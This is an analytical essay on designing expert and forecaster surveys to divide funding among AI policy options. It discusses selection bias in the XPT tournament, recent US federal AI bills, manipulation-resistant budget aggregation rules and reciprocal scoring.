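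Even forecasters with excellent records can differ enormously about rare events. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, describes eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

AI may soon take over the kind of forecasting that superforecasters do best. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A funder could therefore get cheap forecasts of whether a bill will pass and update them every week.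 But a funder needs conditional forecasts to estimate a policy's effect, and whether AI can make those is the first open problem on Alexander's list.

### Do worried people volunteer?

The XPT's 80 experts included 32 in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks generally. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it consider AI a grave danger. The organisers approached university departments and company laboratories, but they also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people to sign up by answering questions about their views on existential risk.

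After the results came out, critics objected that this produced an unusually worried group of experts. A specialist who thinks AI might end the world has more reason to spend months arguing about it than one who thinks the idea is silly. The dropout rates make this objection more plausible, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One critic suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and that this explained much of their worry.

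The movement's members would have shifted the median most if every expert who had been to a meetup was more worried than the median expert. In that case, only about one in seven of the other experts would have been that worried. The real effect must be smaller, because some people at meetups surely had low estimates, but it could still be large.

One reply is that a participant who stayed to the end said they did so because they had promised to, cared about forecasting and wanted the prize money, none of which requires any particular view of AI. Another is that nuclear experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons, so the gap isn't peculiar to AI or to effective altruism. Surveys of AI researchers in general also find a good deal of worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance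 of catastrophic outcomes. These surveys help answer the objection, though worried researchers may be more likely to respond to them too.

A stronger reply is that concern may come from knowledge. The 2025 survey of AI experts found that the people least familiar with the central ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophes. In the XPT, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risks, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Excluding everyone with ties to the movement would therefore exclude many of the people who had studied the question most. But people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

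Answers from nuclear experts provide a partial check on whether specialists exaggerate the risks they study. Williams and colleagues asked which rivalry was most likely to cause a nuclear catastrophe. Experts who had chosen to answer questions on the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% from the others. The researchers found no significant difference for the other three rivalries. Specialists seem slightly more worried about their own subject in some cases, but the difference is much smaller than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI.

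Experts were also more likely to finish the nuclear study than the XPT. 36% of the experts and 29% of the superforecasters dropped out between the invitation and the end of the second survey, a much narrower gap than in the XPT. This is probably mainly because the surveys took hours instead of months.

If volunteers prefer different policies than non-volunteers, that would matter more in a budget survey than if they are only more worried, because all the money goes to AI policies however worried they are. Someone who fears losing control of a very powerful system may favour an international agreement, while a specialist in today's harms may favour incident reporting. A designer could record such views at recruitment and report the budget shares separately for each group.

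### Carrying the method over from nuclear policy

The nuclear study could recruit from an established profession, and 86% of its experts had a relevant master's or doctorate, most often in international relations. It usually required five years' experience. Applied to AI policy in December 2026, that rule would admit people who were already working in a very small field before ChatGPT existed, and exclude many of the people now writing AI laws. A looser rule would admit people whose main expertise is in computer science, economics or arms control.

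But an established profession doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Williams and colleagues recount a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047 at 29%, and 23 non-experts put it at 30%. The profession's main advantage is that its members know what the arguments are. The researchers could summarize the main disputes in four questions, about deterrence, retaliation, disarmament and nuclear energy, and place each respondent on one side or another.

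The policies were also familiar. The test-ban treaty has been open for signature since 1996, and supporters of the crisis network could point to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The newest of the six policies, rules on AI in nuclear command systems, divided experts and superforecasters the most. In AI governance, nearly every option would be as new as those rules.

It was also clear which governments had to act. The crisis network needs all nine nuclear-armed states, and ending sole launch authority needs only the United States. But outside testing of AI models could come from Congress, a state legislature, the European Union or the companies themselves. The White House might even act first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December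 to hire external safety auditors. A respondent who didn't know about that deadline would probably overestimate how much a campaign for outside testing could add.

Finally, everyone could recognise the outcome in the nuclear study, which was 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years. It is harder to say when AI has caused a catastrophe. Some LEAP members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others thought that war or disease could easily kill a tenth of humanity without AI. The choice of outcome also changes which policies look best. Experts thought AI was more likely than not to cause an event that kills 50 people by 2050, and incident reporting might prevent many such events. An international agreement would do little to prevent them, but might be the best protection against a much worse catastrophe.

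Of the four assumptions, a clear outcome is the easiest to meet, because a designer can define one and accept that it leaves out some harms. The assumption of decades of debate cannot be met for a policy that is a few months old.

### Five months of federal bills

Proposals in the US Congress have changed fast enough to make an expert's opinion out of date within months. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote in July 2026 that a draft called the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but that it was worse than nothing as written because it would have overridden many state AI laws.

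On 23 July, members of both parties introduced the draft's rules for advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the move from draft to bill took seven weeks. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

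By September, attention had moved to other proposals. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) listed that bill alongside Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Senator Hawley's safety bill, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

In December, Hashim and colleagues compared three bills, two of them new and the third a revised FRONTIER Act:

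| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

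None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Bullock's main objection in July doesn't apply to them. An expert who shared that objection might have given federal legislation nothing in July and the largest share of the budget in December only because the bills had changed.

"Outside testing" also now covers several different policies. A respondent may trust government evaluators but not private ones, or think that testing achieves little unless someone can stop a release. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. LEAP's median superforecaster expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks that same year. Whether the delay would ruin the bill depends on how fast AI progresses. AI researchers ought to understand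 this best, but they have repeatedly underestimated it.

The chance of adoption is also changing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect make permanent what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, something like the approval of releases began within months of a survey in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict a release by 2028. One Republican backs the SAFE AI Act, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

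The nuclear study was published about eight months after its first survey opened. An AI study that started with the July bill and took as long would be published in March 2027, with rankings of a text that one of the bill's original backers had since revised. Researchers would do better to ask about choices that recur from bill to bill, such as whether the government or private organisations should do the testing, and whether anyone can block a release. They could ask separately, much closer to publication, how likely Congress is to pass any of them.

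## Does it matter that respondents have no real money at stake?

A respondent loses nothing by dividing an imaginary $100 million badly, so she may answer carelessly or favour a policy that would help her employer. Real money might make her more careful, but it would also give her more reason to favour her employer. Either way, she will probably never find out whether she was right.

### Imaginary money

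Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between what people say they would do with money and what they do when the money is real. In its best-known form, people overstate how much they would pay for something. A budget-allocation exercise mostly avoids this because the total is fixed. The problem returns if respondents can leave part of the budget unspent, because they save no real money by doing so.

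Respondents might still divide imaginary money differently from real money. Someone could give 40% to an international agreement because she likes the idea of countries cooperating, but think much harder about whether the campaign for it would succeed if the money were real. Real money doesn't always make people think hard, though. The American savers who split their pension contributions evenly among whatever funds were on offer were investing for their own retirement.

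In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) report an experiment that gives some idea of how people respond when accuracy pays. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and another that five winners drawn at random would get the same prize. Average winnings were about equal, at a little over a dollar per person, but only the first group had a financial reason to be accurate. The median member of that group spent 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the other group, and was more accurate by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

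That is a real effect for such a small prize, although the participants were members of the public making forecasts, not experts dividing a budget. The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey spent a median of two and a quarter hours on it. They had better odds of winning a prize, but the difference in time spent is so large that recruiting conscientious people probably matters more than offering money to careless ones.

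It is also unclear whether respondents take the size of an imaginary sum seriously. The XPT asked about $10,000 and $50 billion, and the nuclear study about $500 million, but neither varied the sum while keeping the rest of the question the same. A sensible respondent's answer should often depend on it. Take the earlier example of three policies with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and logarithmic returns, where funders already spend $60 million, $10 million and $5 million. This is how extra money should go:

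| Extra money | First policy | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| $500 million | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| $50 billion | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The first policy gets none of a $10,000 budget because it already has more than its share of funding, but it gets nearly half of a $500 million budget, which is far larger than current spending. Raising the budget from $500 million to $50 billion hardly changes the split. To test whether respondents consider the amount, a researcher could print current spending on the form and give different respondents different sums. If people divided $10,000 and $500 million in the same way, they would probably be ignoring the size of the budget.

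### People with something to gain

Many AI policy experts work for organisations that these policies would fund or regulate. More than half of LEAP's experts, for example, work in industry or at policy think tanks.

An employee of an AI company might give little to a law requiring outside testing because it would delay her company's products. Someone at a firm that sells tests would profit from that law. A think-tank researcher might apply for the campaign money herself, and she would have the best chance of getting it if it went to a policy she had written about. Less obviously, a large developer that already pays for outside tests may welcome a law that makes its smaller rivals pay too.

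Private interests are hard to tell from honest beliefs, because people often join a testing organisation after deciding that testing matters. Excluding these people would also lose much of the knowledge the survey needs. A designer could instead ask respondents which policies would affect their employer's income, and report the budget with and without the people affected. If testing got 40% from those with a stake in it and 38% from everyone else, private interests would hardly affect the result. A funder should want to know about a gap of 40% to 15%, though it wouldn't prove bias. Superforecasters are useful here because most don't earn a living from AI policy.

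Respondents are less tempted to distort their answers when the money is imaginary, because dividing it pays nobody. But a published result may influence people who control real money, and the temptation grows with how closely those funders follow the survey.

Concern for reputation can also influence answers. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the XPT's experts might have been subconsciously protecting their prestige. The tournament's prizes couldn't fully prevent this, because most of the money rewarded things other than forecasts of extinction, such as persuasive arguments and predictions of smaller disasters.

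### How one exaggerated answer moves the result

Suppose five respondents each give outside testing 40% of the budget. If one of them works for a testing firm and changes her answer to 100%, the mean rises from 40% to 52%, but the median stays at 40%.

In a survey as large as the nuclear study, which had 109 experts, the same change would raise the mean by only about half a percentage point. But a group with a shared interest can have a larger effect. If all 277 of LEAP's experts gave testing 40% of the budget, and the 57 in industry then cut their share for it to zero, the mean would fall to 32%.

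Exaggeration can also get a respondent exactly what she wants. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, describe a voter who prefers to split a budget 60–40 between two options but reports 100–0 to pull the mean her way. Suppose four other people want a 50–50 split. If she answers honestly, the mean is 52–48. If she reports 100–0, it is 60–40, which is her true preference. (Exaggeration paid less in the experiment with AI agents, but there a language model wrote the final budget instead of averaging the answers.)

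The median is harder to manipulate, but the medians for separate policies may not add up to 100%:

| | Testing | Chip enforcement | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Third respondent | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 40% | 120% |

Scaling the medians down until they total 100% gives each policy a third, but it makes exaggeration worthwhile again. An even split is 33 points away from the first respondent's preferred budget, meaning that 33% of the money would have to move to match it. If she reports 50, 50 and 0 instead, the medians become 40, 50 and 40, which scale down to about 31, 38 and 31. That result is only 31 points away from the budget she wants.

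### A rule that resists exaggeration

Freeman and colleagues propose a way of combining budgets that always adds up to 100% and gives respondents nothing to gain by exaggerating. They call it the independent markets mechanism because its results equal the prices in a set of imaginary markets, but it is easier to understand as an adjusted median. This is their own example, with AI policies as the options:

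| | Testing | Chip enforcement | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Third respondent | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean | 47% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |
| Independent markets | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |

For each policy, the rule adds made-up answers to the real ones and takes the median of them all. It adds one more made-up answer than there are respondents, so with three respondents it adds four, and it uses the same four for every policy. The made-up answers all start at zero and spread out evenly, for example to 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and then further. The medians rise as the made-up answers rise, and the rule stops raising them when the medians total 100%.

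In this example, the made-up answers stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60. For testing, the real and made-up answers in order are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so the median is 40.

If the third respondent claims to want 100% for testing and nothing for the other two policies, the mean for testing rises from 47% to 50%. The rule's result doesn't change, because her answer for testing was already above 40% and her answer for the agreement was already below 20%.

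Freeman and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the made-up answers stay where they are, a false answer either leaves a median unchanged or moves it away from what the respondent wants. The made-up answers may then have to move to bring the total back to 100%. That can help her, but never by more than the false answer had already hurt her.

The rule also protects minorities. If six people in ten want to spend everything on testing, three on chips and one on an agreement, those policies get 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget. Another rule that resists exaggeration chooses the budget with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers. If 100 people want everything spent on testing and 99 want everything spent on an agreement, that rule gives all the money to testing.

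Because the independent markets rule protects minorities, it can give a policy less than every respondent wanted. Suppose one person divides the budget 80%, 20% and 0% among three policies, and another divides it 80%, 0% and 20%. The rule gives 60%, 20% and 20%, even though both respondents wanted 80% for the first policy and would prefer 80%, 10% and 10%. Fifty people of each kind would get the same result, so the problem isn't limited to small groups.

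Freeman and colleagues show how to adjust the made-up answers so that each policy's share stays within the range people asked for. But they prove that no rule of this type can both divide money in proportion to each policy's supporters and avoid every result that all the respondents would agree to change. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found other types of rules that resist exaggeration, but proved that the same limits on fairness apply to them. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on the independent markets rule to handle budgets in whole units, which would suit the XPT's question about a hundred researchers.

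For a survey on AI policy, the rule would be a sensible addition to the usual means and medians. It assumes that respondents want the whole budget to be as close as possible to their own, so someone who cares about only one policy may still gain by answering falsely. It also doesn't correct for selfish preferences. If an employee of a testing firm wants all the money to go to testing, she can honestly say so, and her answer will count as much as anyone else's.

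### Paying people to predict each other

Even an honest, careful respondent gets no feedback on whether a policy would prevent a catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Ask everyone to forecast the outcome without any new policy, and then with each policy in place.
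3. Pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance, so a large miss costs much more than a small one.

If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as both teams have answered, rather than waiting decades for the result.

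But forecasters can also win without careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. If the prize depends on matching, nobody gains by departing alone from any of these agreements. But if the others know that one forecaster is diligent, the agreements on zero and 100 million no longer hold, as long as everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer.

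That last assumption is doubtful for AI. After months of argument in the XPT, the experts' median for AI extinction was still eight times the superforecasters'. An expert whose pay depended on matching a team of superforecasters would have had reason to submit their number instead of her own. The XPT avoided this problem by collecting people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. But the reciprocal score depended only on those predictions, so it didn't directly reward people for making their own forecasts accurate.

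The method also discourages people from using information that others don't have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that somebody on the other side will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With a team of 12, it is 28%. Even a very large team may not help an employee of an AI company who has seen confidential test results.

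### Does reciprocal scoring make forecasts more accurate?

The experiment with Covid cases and oil prices had a third group, the reciprocal group, whose prizes depended on how close they came to the superforecasters' answers. This group did almost exactly as well as the group whose prizes depended on the real outcomes, and both did better than the group whose prizes were random. On a second measure, which included how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the real-outcomes group.

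The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* makes a good objection to this evidence. It notes that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of proficient forecasters, which is closer to a method called proxy scoring. The superforecasters on that panel won prizes based on what actually happened, so they had good reason to answer accurately. In full reciprocal scoring, the people being predicted are also trying to predict someone else's answers.

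Karger and colleagues tested the full method in the summer of 2020. Two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted American deaths from Covid under eleven policies and two packages of policies. The teams ranked the options in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). In the combined forecasts, a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last. The forecasters expected the top package to save over 40,000 lives that year.

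This is close to what a funder would want for AI policy, but the agreement between the teams is little evidence of their accuracy. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, but there were almost 379,000. For 2021, they expected 110,000, but there were almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later research partly supported the ranking. It found weak effects for bans on gatherings of more than about 30 people, which fits the forecasters' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked above every other single policy.

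Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and 7 said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. That is small compared with the disagreements about AI, but these forecasters had little reason to favour one Covid policy over another.

There is better evidence that people who predict others well are good forecasters themselves. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong connection between the two skills. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of 894 people, found that comparing forecasters with their peers identified skill more efficiently than comparing them with real outcomes. One reason is that outcomes depend more on luck than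 the crowd's median does. A forecaster who correctly gives rain a 70% chance gets a bad score if the day is dry.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) similarly ranks peer-based measures second only to past accuracy as signs of skill. However, the review leaves out results from methods that ask people to predict their peers' answers, and mostly supports the simpler test of whether someone's own forecasts are close to the consensus.

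### Why were the best predictors of others less worried?

In the XPT, people who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of the risks from AI and from other causes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores on this measure put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth with the worst scores put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the high scorers probably understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust them.

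They may just have known their peers, as Hadshar warns about the superforecasters. Or people may judge others by themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% may assume that many others are nearly as worried, and so overestimate the group's median, while someone close to the median gets it right with no special insight. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top-scoring superforecasters' median for AI extinction was less than a quarter of their group's, though there were only 16 of these top scorers.

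The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with good records on short-range questions were not less worried, which suggests that better forecasting doesn't explain why high scorers were. High scorers aren't always the cautious ones in other fields, either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems that could have experiences of their own, and found that skill at predicting peers was unrelated to most of the experts' other beliefs. The exception was that better predictors expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to match that of a trillion humans sooner. The survey measured this skill with just two questions, and according to the paper, predicting one's peers may reveal little about whose views are right.

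Karger and colleagues advised in 2022 that researchers treat such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies". On this evidence, reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to make people work harder on questions that nobody can check, but it provides only weak grounds for trusting the less worried half of a panel.

Reciprocal scoring, which pays respondents for predicting the other group's answers, would suit some parts of a budget survey better than others. Applied to the budget itself, it would mostly reward conventional opinions. An expert who knew of an overlooked flaw in a testing law would lose money by giving that law a smaller share. It would be better to score the forecasts behind the budget, using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of how much each policy would cut the risk and real outcomes for forecasts of whether governments will adopt it.

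### When grants depend on the answers

Funders who give away real money have to make similar judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks its evaluators for more detail than a percentage. Each evaluator estimates how valuable additional money would be to an applicant at different levels of funding. Software uses these estimates to simulate how each evaluator would divide the money. The evaluators then discuss the results, and the donors make the final decisions.

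Unlike a plain budget, the curves record how quickly each evaluator thinks returns diminish. Real grants also make conflicts of interest more serious, because an evaluator's answer can affect whether a friend or rival can pay staff.

The forecasting company FutureSearch publishes forecasts, updated in July 2026, of what AI safety organisations would achieve with different amounts of a donor's money. Each forecast is about an outcome that people can check, usually by the end of 2028. For the research group Palisade, the outcome is that two separate congressional or agency documents refer to findings it publishes after August 2026. For the campaign group PauseAI US, it is that at least ten sitting members of Congress sign a single document. For another campaign, it is that 250 lawmakers support it, up from 120–130 now.

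These forecasts resemble the nuclear study's estimates of the chance of adoption with and without funding, but they concern real organisations and have a deadline only two years away, so they will provide some of the feedback that budget surveys lack. They also account for existing funding. One research group had merged into a larger nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people, so FutureSearch expected a single grant to make much less difference. For another project, it warned that a very large grant might crowd out later ones.

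A donor should still be careful when comparing the organisations, because their tests differ so much. Two citations might be easier to get than ten signatures, so a bigger rise in one organisation's chances doesn't mean a grant to it would do more good. The tests also miss less visible influence. FutureSearch notes that many AI developers already use tools from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, but their use counts only if official evaluation documents name the tools.

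It is also easy to focus on a project's chances of success rather than how much a grant would improve them. FutureSearch raised its estimate of one project's chances by one percentage point at every level of funding, which makes the project look slightly better but leaves the value of a grant the same.

A survey could use real money on a small scale. A funder could set aside $100,000 for campaign groups, draw one respondent's form at random and pay out the money as that respondent had divided it. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, since the chosen form alone would decide who got the money. Respondents might reasonably divide $100,000 differently from $100 million, though, and the funder would have to bar payments to their own employers.
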